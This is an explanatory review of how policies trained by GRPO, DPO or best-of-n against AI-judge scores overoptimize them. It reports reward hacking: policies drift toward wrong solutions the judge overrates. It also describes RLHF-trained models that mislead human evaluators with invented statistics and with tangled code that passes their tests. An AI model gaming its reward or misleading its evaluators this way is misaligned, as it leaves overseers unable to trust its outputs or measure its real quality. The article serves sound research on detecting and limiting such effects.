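# Overoptimization of language-model judge rewards for reasoning quality

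## How an AI judge's score becomes a reward for reasoning

Large language models solve many problems by writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer, which researchers call chain of thought. Developers improve this reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a procedure scores the attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. In mathematics, a short program can often score the attempt by comparing the final answer with a known one. No such program exists for an essay or a piece of medical advice, and even in mathematics a correct final answer is weak evidence that the steps before it are valid. Developers therefore also use a second language model to grade the attempt.

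The model in training is the policy, and the model that grades it is the judge. The judge's score is a proxy score because it stands in for the quality developers want but cannot measure directly. A judge is frozen if nobody updates it while the policy trains, and reference-free if it sees the problem and the proposed solution but no correct answer. When training optimizes a proxy score heavily, the score can keep rising after the reasoning has stopped improving. Researchers call this overoptimization.

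### One training step

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. At each step, the policy received eight problems and wrote eight solutions to each. A frozen judge then received each problem with one solution, without a reference answer, and a prompt asking whether the final answer was correct, Yes or No. To compute the reward, the training code took the difference between the judge's raw output values for the words "Yes" and "No" and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

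The update rule is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained an additional network, about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each solution with the others written for the same problem. For solution *i* in a group with rewards *r*, the advantage is

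A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose four solutions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.30. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly +1.15, +0.82, −0.82 and −1.15. The update makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the first two solutions somewhat more probable in its context, and every token in the last two less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any probability far in a single update. The updated policy then generates new solutions, and the cycle repeats. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps. *OR Else* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek-R1 later applied the same group-relative method at larger scale.

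This calculation uses only the scores. At step 57 of one run, the 1.5B policy had to add 5, 8 and 28 pictures and wrote 31 instead of 41. Every earlier step in the solution was right, and a 7B judge gave it 0.82. If the other solutions in its group scored lower on average, the update made that solution more likely, as it would have for a correct one. Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, eight correct solutions with scores between 0.90 and 0.92 produce advantages as large as eight solutions spread in the same pattern between 0.1 and 0.9. A trivial difference in the judge's scores can therefore cause a full-sized update.

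Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same loop on open-ended instructions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their judges grade from 0 to 9, and the reward is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Training for up to 1,200 steps took around 120 hours. When the judge wrote out reasoning before grading, running it took as many machines as training the policy.

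### Best-of-n and preference training

A judge's score can also be used to select answers without any training. In best-of-n, the policy generates n answers to a problem and the judge picks the one it scores highest. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested its reward models (models trained to score solutions) this way, with 1,860 solutions to each competition mathematics problem. A larger n increases the chance of generating a good answer, but also of generating one that the judge overrates.

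Direct preference optimization (DPO) does change the policy's weights, but it works from pairs. In the procedure of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the starting model writes two answers to each prompt, someone labels one as better, and training minimizes

−log σ( β·log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β·log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the policy can move from the starting model. Training aims to raise the probability of the preferred answer, relative to its probability under the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one.

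People supplied the labels in the original design, but a judge can supply them instead. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer GSM8K problems and accept or reject their own answers without a reference, then trained the models by DPO to prefer the accepted ones. For the 4B model, in an output format that suppressed written reasoning, the judge's pass rate on the test set rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20.

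### KL divergence

Researchers usually measure how far optimization has moved the policy by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over outputs sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a policy has only two possible outputs, A and B, each with probability 0.5, and training raises the probability of A to 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If A had started at 0.01 and ended at the same 0.9, the divergence would be about 3.8 nats. Making a rare behavior common produces a much larger divergence than strengthening a frequent one.

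For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers estimate the divergence from sampled answers. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing stages of optimization within one method, but it is a poor guide for comparing different methods. Many training recipes subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point; Wang and Liu and colleagues left out that penalty.

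### Final answers and reasoning steps

A reward can be based on the final answer or on the steps that lead to it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. A model rewarded for correct final answers got 23.5% of them wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. Among solutions with correct final answers, human annotators found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of those from the first model and 11.4% of those from the second, though the paper reports considerable noise in these rates. When asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days, the model gave the right number, 12, after writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

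GRPO can use step rewards with a small change. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant in which a model scores each step of a solution. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it, so different parts of the solution can receive different credit.

A judge may read the reasoning without rewarding its quality. Wang's judge receives the whole solution, but the prompt asks only about the final answer, and Wang also measures success by final answers. Results from designs like this are only indirect evidence about reasoning quality. Uesato and colleagues expect the mismatch between answer quality and reasoning quality to be mild in mathematics, because a wrong step there usually makes the answer wrong, while in other fields bad behavior along the way may help produce a highly rated result.

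### Kinds of judge

The oldest kind of AI judge is the trained reward model, a language model with an extra output that returns a single number. Developers usually train it on comparisons between pairs of answers, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues trained such reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model given a written question, as in Wang's experiments, and needs no special training. It can also be given a reference answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gave a 1.5B-parameter judge the true answer along with the policy's response and had it grade correctness from 1 to 5. Even then, without any restraint on training, the judge's score climbed sharply while test accuracy peaked early.

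A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Liu and colleagues built reasoning and non-reasoning judges from the same Qwen3 family. They trained the non-reasoning judges to output a grade directly. They first trained the reasoning judges to imitate the written reasoning and grades of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then used reinforcement learning to reward grades close to the larger model's.

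Process reward models score each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on human labels to estimate the probability that a step is correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 each therefore scores about 0.60. *VeriGate* (2026) distinguishes process reward models that return only a number from those that write a critique. A prompted judge can also score steps. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a judge to write a note of at most twelve words on each step and give the step a mark of +1, 0 or −1.

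A rubric judge scores a response using the prompt and a list of criteria that developers supply. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used rubric judges for instruction following and health questions. These kinds of judge overlap, since a rubric judge may well reason before it scores.

### The argument for training on a judge's score

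The case for using judges to train reasoning has four parts.

1. A model that earns reward only for methods people endorse does not profit by methods nobody would approve.
2. People cannot read every solution that training produces.
3. An AI judge with written principles agrees with people on ordinary samples.
4. So training on the judge's score yields reasoning that people endorse.

Uesato and colleagues support premise (1) with a hypothetical assistant that is rewarded for users' total satisfaction. The assistant could increase its reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If evaluators instead score each action on its merits, an action earns no extra reward for the change in preferences it later causes. Uesato and colleagues present this as a motivation that still needs empirical support. Lightman and colleagues make the related point that step-level feedback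 directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse.

Premise (2) follows mostly from the number of solutions involved. Uesato and colleagues trained their process reward model on human labels for 1,560 solutions, while a 150-step run with Wang's recipe, which is small by current standards, produces 9,600 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels, but these covered only 75,000 solutions, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human step labels as reliable but expensive and hard to scale.

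The evidence for premise (3) is mixed. One of Uesato and colleagues' reward models agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, although it was trained using only final answers. But that model worked on easy mathematics and was not a judge with written principles. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, reports that a judge's exact agreement with human labels was 80% on the 15 directories used to tune its prompt, but 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories.

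Even if premise (3) holds, the conclusion does not follow, because (3) concerns the solutions that the policy writes before training, and training changes them. If the policy cannot solve a problem, all eight of its solutions are wrong. A perfect judge of correctness would score them equally, and GRPO would make no update. An imperfect judge scores them differently, and the update favors whichever wrong solution scores highest. Over many steps, this moves the policy towards solutions that the judge overrates, including kinds that were too rare at the start to affect a measured agreement rate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general process, in which strong optimization pushes the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

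Wang's best judge, a 7B model with its threshold set to accept 80% of correct solutions, at first accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong ones. In steps 101 to 150, the unchanged judge accepted 47%. Part of this rise could be a selection effect, since the policy made fewer errors in its training samples as the run went on, and the remaining errors may have been harder to spot. That explanation fits Zhou's data less well, because the number of wrong answers barely changed while the share that a frozen 8B judge accepted rose from 0.44 to 0.93. But Zhou measured this on only 128 problems, and a judge that accepts 44% of wrong answers before training hardly satisfies premise (3).

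After fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues' reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, but gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained against them very differently. A developer choosing between the judges by test-set agreement alone would have missed the difference between the policies.

The argument therefore needs to replace premise (3) with a stronger one, that the judge agrees with people on the solutions the trained policy writes, including those it writes because the judge scored similar ones highly. Nobody can check this fully in advance, since those solutions do not exist until training produces them. One reason Rafailov and colleagues give for limiting KL divergence is that it keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. If the stronger premise fails, premise (1) loses its force as well, because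 nobody would approve of a policy gaining reward from the judge's errors.

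## What overoptimization means, and which standard of quality it is measured against

The case for judge rewards depends on how well the judge scores the trained policy's solutions. Researchers check this by comparing the judge's score (the proxy score) with a gold standard, a measure of quality that training never uses. Let P be the policy's average proxy score and G its average gold-standard score. Both change with optimization pressure, which is how hard training or selection has pushed the policy towards a high proxy score. Researchers measure this pressure by training steps, KL divergence or the n of best-of-n. Overoptimization is the stage at which more pressure raises P but leaves G level or lowers it.

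Some researchers use narrower definitions. Wang uses "overoptimization" only for runs where optimizing the proxy score first helps and then hurts, which excludes runs where accuracy never improved. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites a definition of reward hacking that requires true performance to fall. The wider definition also covers runs that improve only the judge's score, which a developer would want to know about.

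### Three patterns

In one pattern, G rises and then falls. Early in training, the policy's solutions differ a lot in quality, so the ones that score highest are mostly better. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, more of the remaining difference in score comes from the judge's errors, and further training reinforces solutions that the judge overrates. Gao and colleagues describe this pattern for trained reward models. A developer who stops near the peak keeps a better model than the one training started with.

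In another pattern, G stays flat while P rises, as in Zhou's GSM8K runs, so G has no peak at which to stop training. But a flat G can also mean that the training was too short for any reward to help, so the experiment needs a control run with a correct reward. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the known answer instead of the judge's verdict, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the judge's overestimate hardly changed.

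In Wang's control runs, which rewarded correct final answers, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose by 0.054 in 150 steps (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges were responsible for its failure to improve when they supplied the reward. The 0.5B policy gained only 0.022, and the interval included zero, so its flat accuracy under some judges is weak evidence against them. The evidence is stronger against two other judges, under which its accuracy fell from 0.33 to below 0.10, while its control run ended at 0.32.

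Overoptimization is hardest to detect when G rises because the gold standard has the same weakness as the judge. On a chart this looks like successful training, and only a better standard reveals the problem. Liu and colleagues found a case among AI judges in which policies trained against reasoning judges earned high ratings from a stronger judge, partly by writing adversarial outputs that exploit the grader's weaknesses.

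The same run can show different patterns depending on how accuracy is measured. In 11 of Wang's 12 pairings of a policy with a judge, accuracy on the training samples, which are drawn at random from the policy's output distribution, rose early and then fell. When Wang instead tested the policy on held-out problems, taking the most probable token each time, average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any pairing. Wang checked four of the pairings that had shown a rise and found that training had mostly made the random samples more like the answers that were already most probable under the policy. The early rise was a real improvement for anyone who samples from the policy, but it reflected little gain in problem-solving ability.

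### Ordinary error and random noise

A judge makes mistakes before training starts, and those mistakes alone are not overoptimization. The judge-truth gap is the share of solutions the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. In Zhou's main experiment, the gap was 0.51 at the start, because the judge accepted 72% of solutions and 21% were correct. By the end of training it was 0.74. Only the increase of 0.23 is evidence of overoptimization, and a developer who measured the gap only after training could not have separated that increase from the initial gap.

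Wang removes the starting error with a quantity called the fooled fraction:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FPR₀ is its value before training. h is 0 if the judge accepts wrong solutions as often as it did before training, and 1 if it accepts all of them. For the 7B judge whose FPR rose from 16% to 47%, h is (0.47 − 0.16) / 0.84, or about 0.37.

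If a judge's score for the same solution varies randomly from one call to the next, the errors push the policy in no consistent direction. They mostly cancel over many updates, and their main effect is to slow learning. A systematic error is tied to some feature of the solution, such as a confident but wrong setup, so the policy can learn to produce that feature more often.

Best-of-n complicates this, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the response's quality, even if the judge has no systematic bias. Scoring the winner again with fresh judge calls removes the part of the overestimate that comes from noise. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the noise directly by running a judge five times on the same response and criterion and averaging the agreement over the ten possible pairs of verdicts. High agreement does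 not make a judge accurate, since a judge can make the same mistake in all five runs, and training can then learn to exploit that mistake.

The gold standard is noisy too. Wang measured accuracy on 200 problems, which gives a standard error of about 0.034, so "flat" in those results means that any change was too small to detect.

### Four gold standards and two test solutions

Two short solutions show what different gold standards can detect. One, a picture-counting solution from Wang's runs, makes two correct additions and then gives the wrong total, 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The 7B judge accepted it.

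The other solution is invented for comparison. A school has 64 pupils, 16 of whom cycle to school, and the question asks what fraction cycle. The solution writes 16/64, crosses out the 6 in the top and bottom numbers, and answers 1/4. The answer is right by coincidence, since the same step would wrongly turn 13/36 into 1/6.

| Gold standard | 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 | 16/64 = 1/4 by crossing out sixes | What it misses |
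|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer match | Rejects | Accepts | Invalid steps that lead to a right answer; right answers in an unexpected format |
| Validity of each step | Rejects at the last step | Rejects | True steps that do not serve the problem, unless the marker also checks the plan |
| Stronger AI judge | Rejects if it redoes the sum | Rejects if it checks the step | Errors it shares with the training judge |
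| Human experts | Reject with a little care | Reject with a little care | Errors too well hidden to find in the time available |

Matching the final answer takes little compute, and a policy cannot learn to persuade a matching program, but the program can still extract the wrong answer. Wang's program looked for a number after an agreed marker and otherwise took the last number in the text, so it extracted 2 from a solution ending "240 oysters in 2 hours". Of 300 sampled solutions that the program marked wrong and the judge accepted, 17 were right. Twelve of these came from a single pairing of policy and judge, where correcting such errors lowered the fooled fraction from 0.41 to 0.37. An earlier version required the marker and rejected correct solutions once the policies stopped writing it, so a change of format during training could look like a loss of ability.

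Step-by-step marking catches both test solutions, but its result depends on what the marker checks and how the marks are combined. Two of the three calculations in the pictures problem are right, so an average gives the solution 0.67, while a rule that every step must be valid gives it zero. A marker who checks only the arithmetic on each line, and not whether the line answers the question, would miss many errors. An AI agent classified the first error in 220 accepted solutions from Wang's runs and found a wrong plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation, in 127 of them and an arithmetic slip in 54. A person or another model must also mark the steps, and any mistakes they make affect the score.

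A stronger AI judge can grade work that has no answer key, but it may accept the same wrong solutions as the training judge. Zhou gave the 4B policy's answers to a 14B model that was not used in training. The 14B model accepted 57% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 77% of those it gave after. Combined with its acceptance rates for correct answers, these figures imply that the policy's overall pass rate rose from about 65% to 80%. Using the 14B model as the gold standard would have shown a large improvement, although the policy's accuracy had not changed.

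### When human approval rises without correctness

Training can also lead models to mislead people, whose judgment seems the natural last resort for measuring quality. The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a policy against a reward model. The paper compared models with about 7 billion parameters before and after RLHF by asking people to judge their outputs.

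In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer. Wen and colleagues trained the policy against two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences collected on the website Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and about 34 tests per problem determined whether each program was correct. During training, a program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests, with no reward model involved. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with about two simple tests each.

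The evaluators were 35 experienced English readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct decisions. Each task used 250 questions.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
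|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. If approval had been the gold standard, the results would have shown an improvement of 6 to 14 points. The false-positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the later errors did not fall on harder questions. Lower evaluator effort does not explain the result, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

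After training, the models' wrong outputs were better suited to the evaluators' habits. Arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less and cited more plausible invented statistics. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on writing tests, and some of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

These results show that hurried people are a poor gold standard after optimization, but they are weaker evidence about experts with time to work. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, and the evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time on a two-way choice even before training. Humans also set the correct answers, and they differed from the evaluators mainly in having no time limit and pooling their judgments. The programming result is also weaker evidence about judge rewards, because a program can obviously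 pass two tests and still be wrong.

Zhou later studied the same effect with an AI judge in place of the human evaluators. To test it directly with human grading, researchers would train a policy against an AI judge of reasoning, then ask experts to check each step of the policy's reasoning without a time limit. Zhou and Wang instead measured final answers, while Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used larger AI models to measure quality. Their results don't show how often a careful expert would accept the reasoning that these judges reward.

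### Why agreement on a test set predicts training poorly

Developers often validate a judge by measuring its agreement with reference labels on a fixed set of answers. This measure can be misleading even before training changes the policy, because it mixes two abilities. A judge may recognize that the answers to one prompt are generally better than the answers to another, or it may recognize which of several answers to the same prompt is best. Best-of-n and GRPO use only the second ability. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes any part of the score that all solutions to a problem share.

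Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. The judge was GPT-5, scoring from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 after Landesberg removed each prompt's average. To measure the value of the judge's choices, Landesberg used

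recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

where each term is the average reference score of the chosen answers. Recovery was 21%, so the judge captured about a fifth of the gain that perfect selection would bring. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, when guessing would give roughly 25%.

Ties explain part of this. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. If it ties four answers with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the choice among them is random and the expected quality is about 0.74, however well the judge separates good prompts from bad ones.

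A judge's measured quality also depends on which answers it is tested on. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67%, although the same judge was no better at choosing among the original four answers. A policy in training produces solutions that resemble each other, so the test with the bad answers is a poor guide to how well the judge will distinguish them.

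Recovery was also only about 30% on 512 mathematics problems where the reference was whether the answer was correct. This suggests that the low recovery in the main experiment does not arise just because its reference scores are themselves stand-ins for quality. Landesberg tested selection with a fixed judge and a fixed set of answers and did not train any model, so the extension to GRPO is inferred from the arithmetic of the method.

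Zhang and colleagues used rubric judges to train policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. One version of the judge answered True or False for each criterion, and another gave a rating from 0 to 10. With the 20-billion-parameter judge gpt-oss-20b, ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than True/False answers did in all four settings, yet produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings created fewer ties within each group of eight responses. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so a slightly less accurate judge can train a better policy if it separates the responses.

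Many of the differences between policies were small, such as 0.158 against 0.164 on a health benchmark, where the lower score had a standard deviation of 0.014. Three AI models voted on the reference labels, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, also graded the final policies, so the larger gains could partly reflect outputs that merely appeal to graders of this kind. Agreement and usefulness also sometimes declined together. Checking all the criteria in one call generally made the judge less accurate, and it produced the worse policy more often than not.

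Fixed-set measurements are still somewhat informative. In Wang's runs, judges that better separated the starting policy's correct solutions from its wrong ones tended to have a lower fooled fraction late in training. A more relevant test would have the judge rank several similar solutions to the same problem, and repeat this with new solutions as the policy changes.

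## How the gap between judge score and true quality grows with optimization pressure

Research on how overoptimization develops usually starts from two formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022. Each gives the gold-standard score as a function of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, so a developer who knew the constants could calculate where quality peaks and stop optimizing there. The formulas describe trained reward models, which return a number, so a different calculation is needed for judges that only accept or reject a solution.

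### The experiment behind the formulas

Measuring how quality changes with optimization pressure requires rating answers at many levels of pressure, and human ratings were too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, always marking the answer it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and compared the proxy's scores with the gold model's.

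Averaged over prompts, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fit these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

R is the gain in average gold score over the starting policy. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy, and b shrinks as the proxy gets larger. Roughly, a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it.

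The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger than the evidence for the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several alternatives on data they already had.

Results for a single prompt are much less orderly than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" at n = 10, which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. The gold standard is itself only a reward model, and it scored the pothole answer above the usual solution to the riddle.

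### Where quality peaks

For best-of-n, R(d) = a·d − b·d². The slope, a − 2b·d, is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gain peaks at a²/(4b). The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

To express this in numbers of samples, suppose two hypothetical judges both have a = 1, but one has b = 0.25 and the other has b = 0.2. The KL divergences in the table come from the best-of-n formula given earlier.

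| n | KL divergence | d | Gain with b = 0.25 | Gain with b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.20 |
| 1,407 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

Reducing b by a fifth raises the best attainable quality by a quarter, but a developer needs almost ten times as many samples to reach it. Under this formula, misjudging the best n by a factor of ten lowers quality only a little. With b = 0.25, quality peaks at 147 samples and is only 0.10 lower at 16 samples and 0.06 lower at 1,407.

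For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d. It is zero at ln d = a/b − 1, so quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b·e^(a/b − 1). Because a/b is in the exponent, the position of the peak is much more sensitive to this ratio than it is for best-of-n. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7.4 to about 20. The same one-fifth reduction in b moved the best-of-n peak only from 4 to 6.25. A small error in estimating b could lead a developer to stop reinforcement learning far too early or far too late.

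The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it probably fails there. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse.

The size of the gap follows from the same curves if the proxy score rises roughly in a straight line, c·d. For best-of-n, the gap is then

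c·d − (a·d − b·d²) = (c − a)·d + b·d²

The gap grows from the start of optimization, long before true quality peaks. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 1.2, it is 0.45 at d = 1 and 1.40 at d = 2. The straight line only approximates the proxy scores. Gao and colleagues found that these scores curved slightly and that no simple formula fitted them well.

### Why quality falls and does not just lag behind

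Random error in the judge's score can explain part of the gap, but not the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in gold score is then a fixed share of the gain in proxy score:

share = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality. In that case, more optimization always improves quality, but by less than it raises the score.

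True quality can fall only if its relation to the score changes as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer one is usually better. The model learns to reward length, and optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They attribute the term (c − a)·d mostly to noise and the term b·d² mostly to failures like this. Their interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the noise separately.

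Policy size made less difference than they expected. A 6B policy started with better answers than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They tested only these two sizes.

The main weakness of this evidence for reasoning is its gold standard, a 6B reward model that scored general answers. Nobody checked whether those answers were correct or well argued. The experiment shows how a smaller reward model departs from the larger one that supplied its labels, so it cannot reveal errors that the two share.

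### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump-shaped curve with DPO, even though DPO trains on pairs of answers and never queries a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, that apply different loss functions to the same kind of pairs. For each method they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. Their gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

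With a weak constraint, most runs produced their best summaries after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1B model declined almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or none.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement learning formula, d(a − b·ln d), to the GPT-4 win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic curve in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula. These data therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but they aren't enough to tell which of the two formulas is right.

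A policy can go wrong even without a reward model to exploit. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the training data contain only two comparisons, one preferring answer 1 to answer 2 and one preferring the reverse. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of these two answers. A policy that gives each of them a probability of one half minimizes the loss, and so does a policy that puts almost all its probability on answer 3, which nobody rated. Real datasets cover a tiny part of all possible answers, so training only loosely determines the probabilities of most answers.

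The training statistics were poor predictors of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little relation to the loss or to how accurately the policy's own probabilities ranked the pairs. Developers who want to stop training at the peak would therefore need a separate gold standard. The win rates could also overstate quality where the trained policies' outputs match GPT-4's preferences, since GPT-4 is itself an AI judge.

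### How the amount of data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found that more training data improved their proxies, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit that depends on both the amount of data and the KL divergence.

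In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The training data contain M comparisons, which involve at most 2M different answers. Only a fraction p of those answers is relevant to any one prompt. The data reveal nothing about the other answers, so the policy can do no better than to pick the best of about 2pM. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2·ln N). The KL divergence sets a separate limit, because a policy that stays within a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies:

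gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

They also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of this limit. They recommend letting K grow in line with ln(pM), because a smaller K leaves possible gains unused and a larger one adds divergence without enough data to improve quality. Increasing the number of relevant comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by only about 38%.

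The limit describes how much quality a policy could gain, but not how fast quality falls when the policy is optimized too far. It therefore adds to the earlier formulas but cannot replace them.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the 0.6B proxy with noise-free labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for one in M.

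However, a curve in ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it fitted the 0.6B proxy slightly better than √(ln M) did. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but only weak evidence for the exact √(ln M) formula. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and only about 8% of the training prompts were about mathematics.

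None of this gives a developer a number for a prompted judge, which has no set of comparisons to count and so no obvious value for M.

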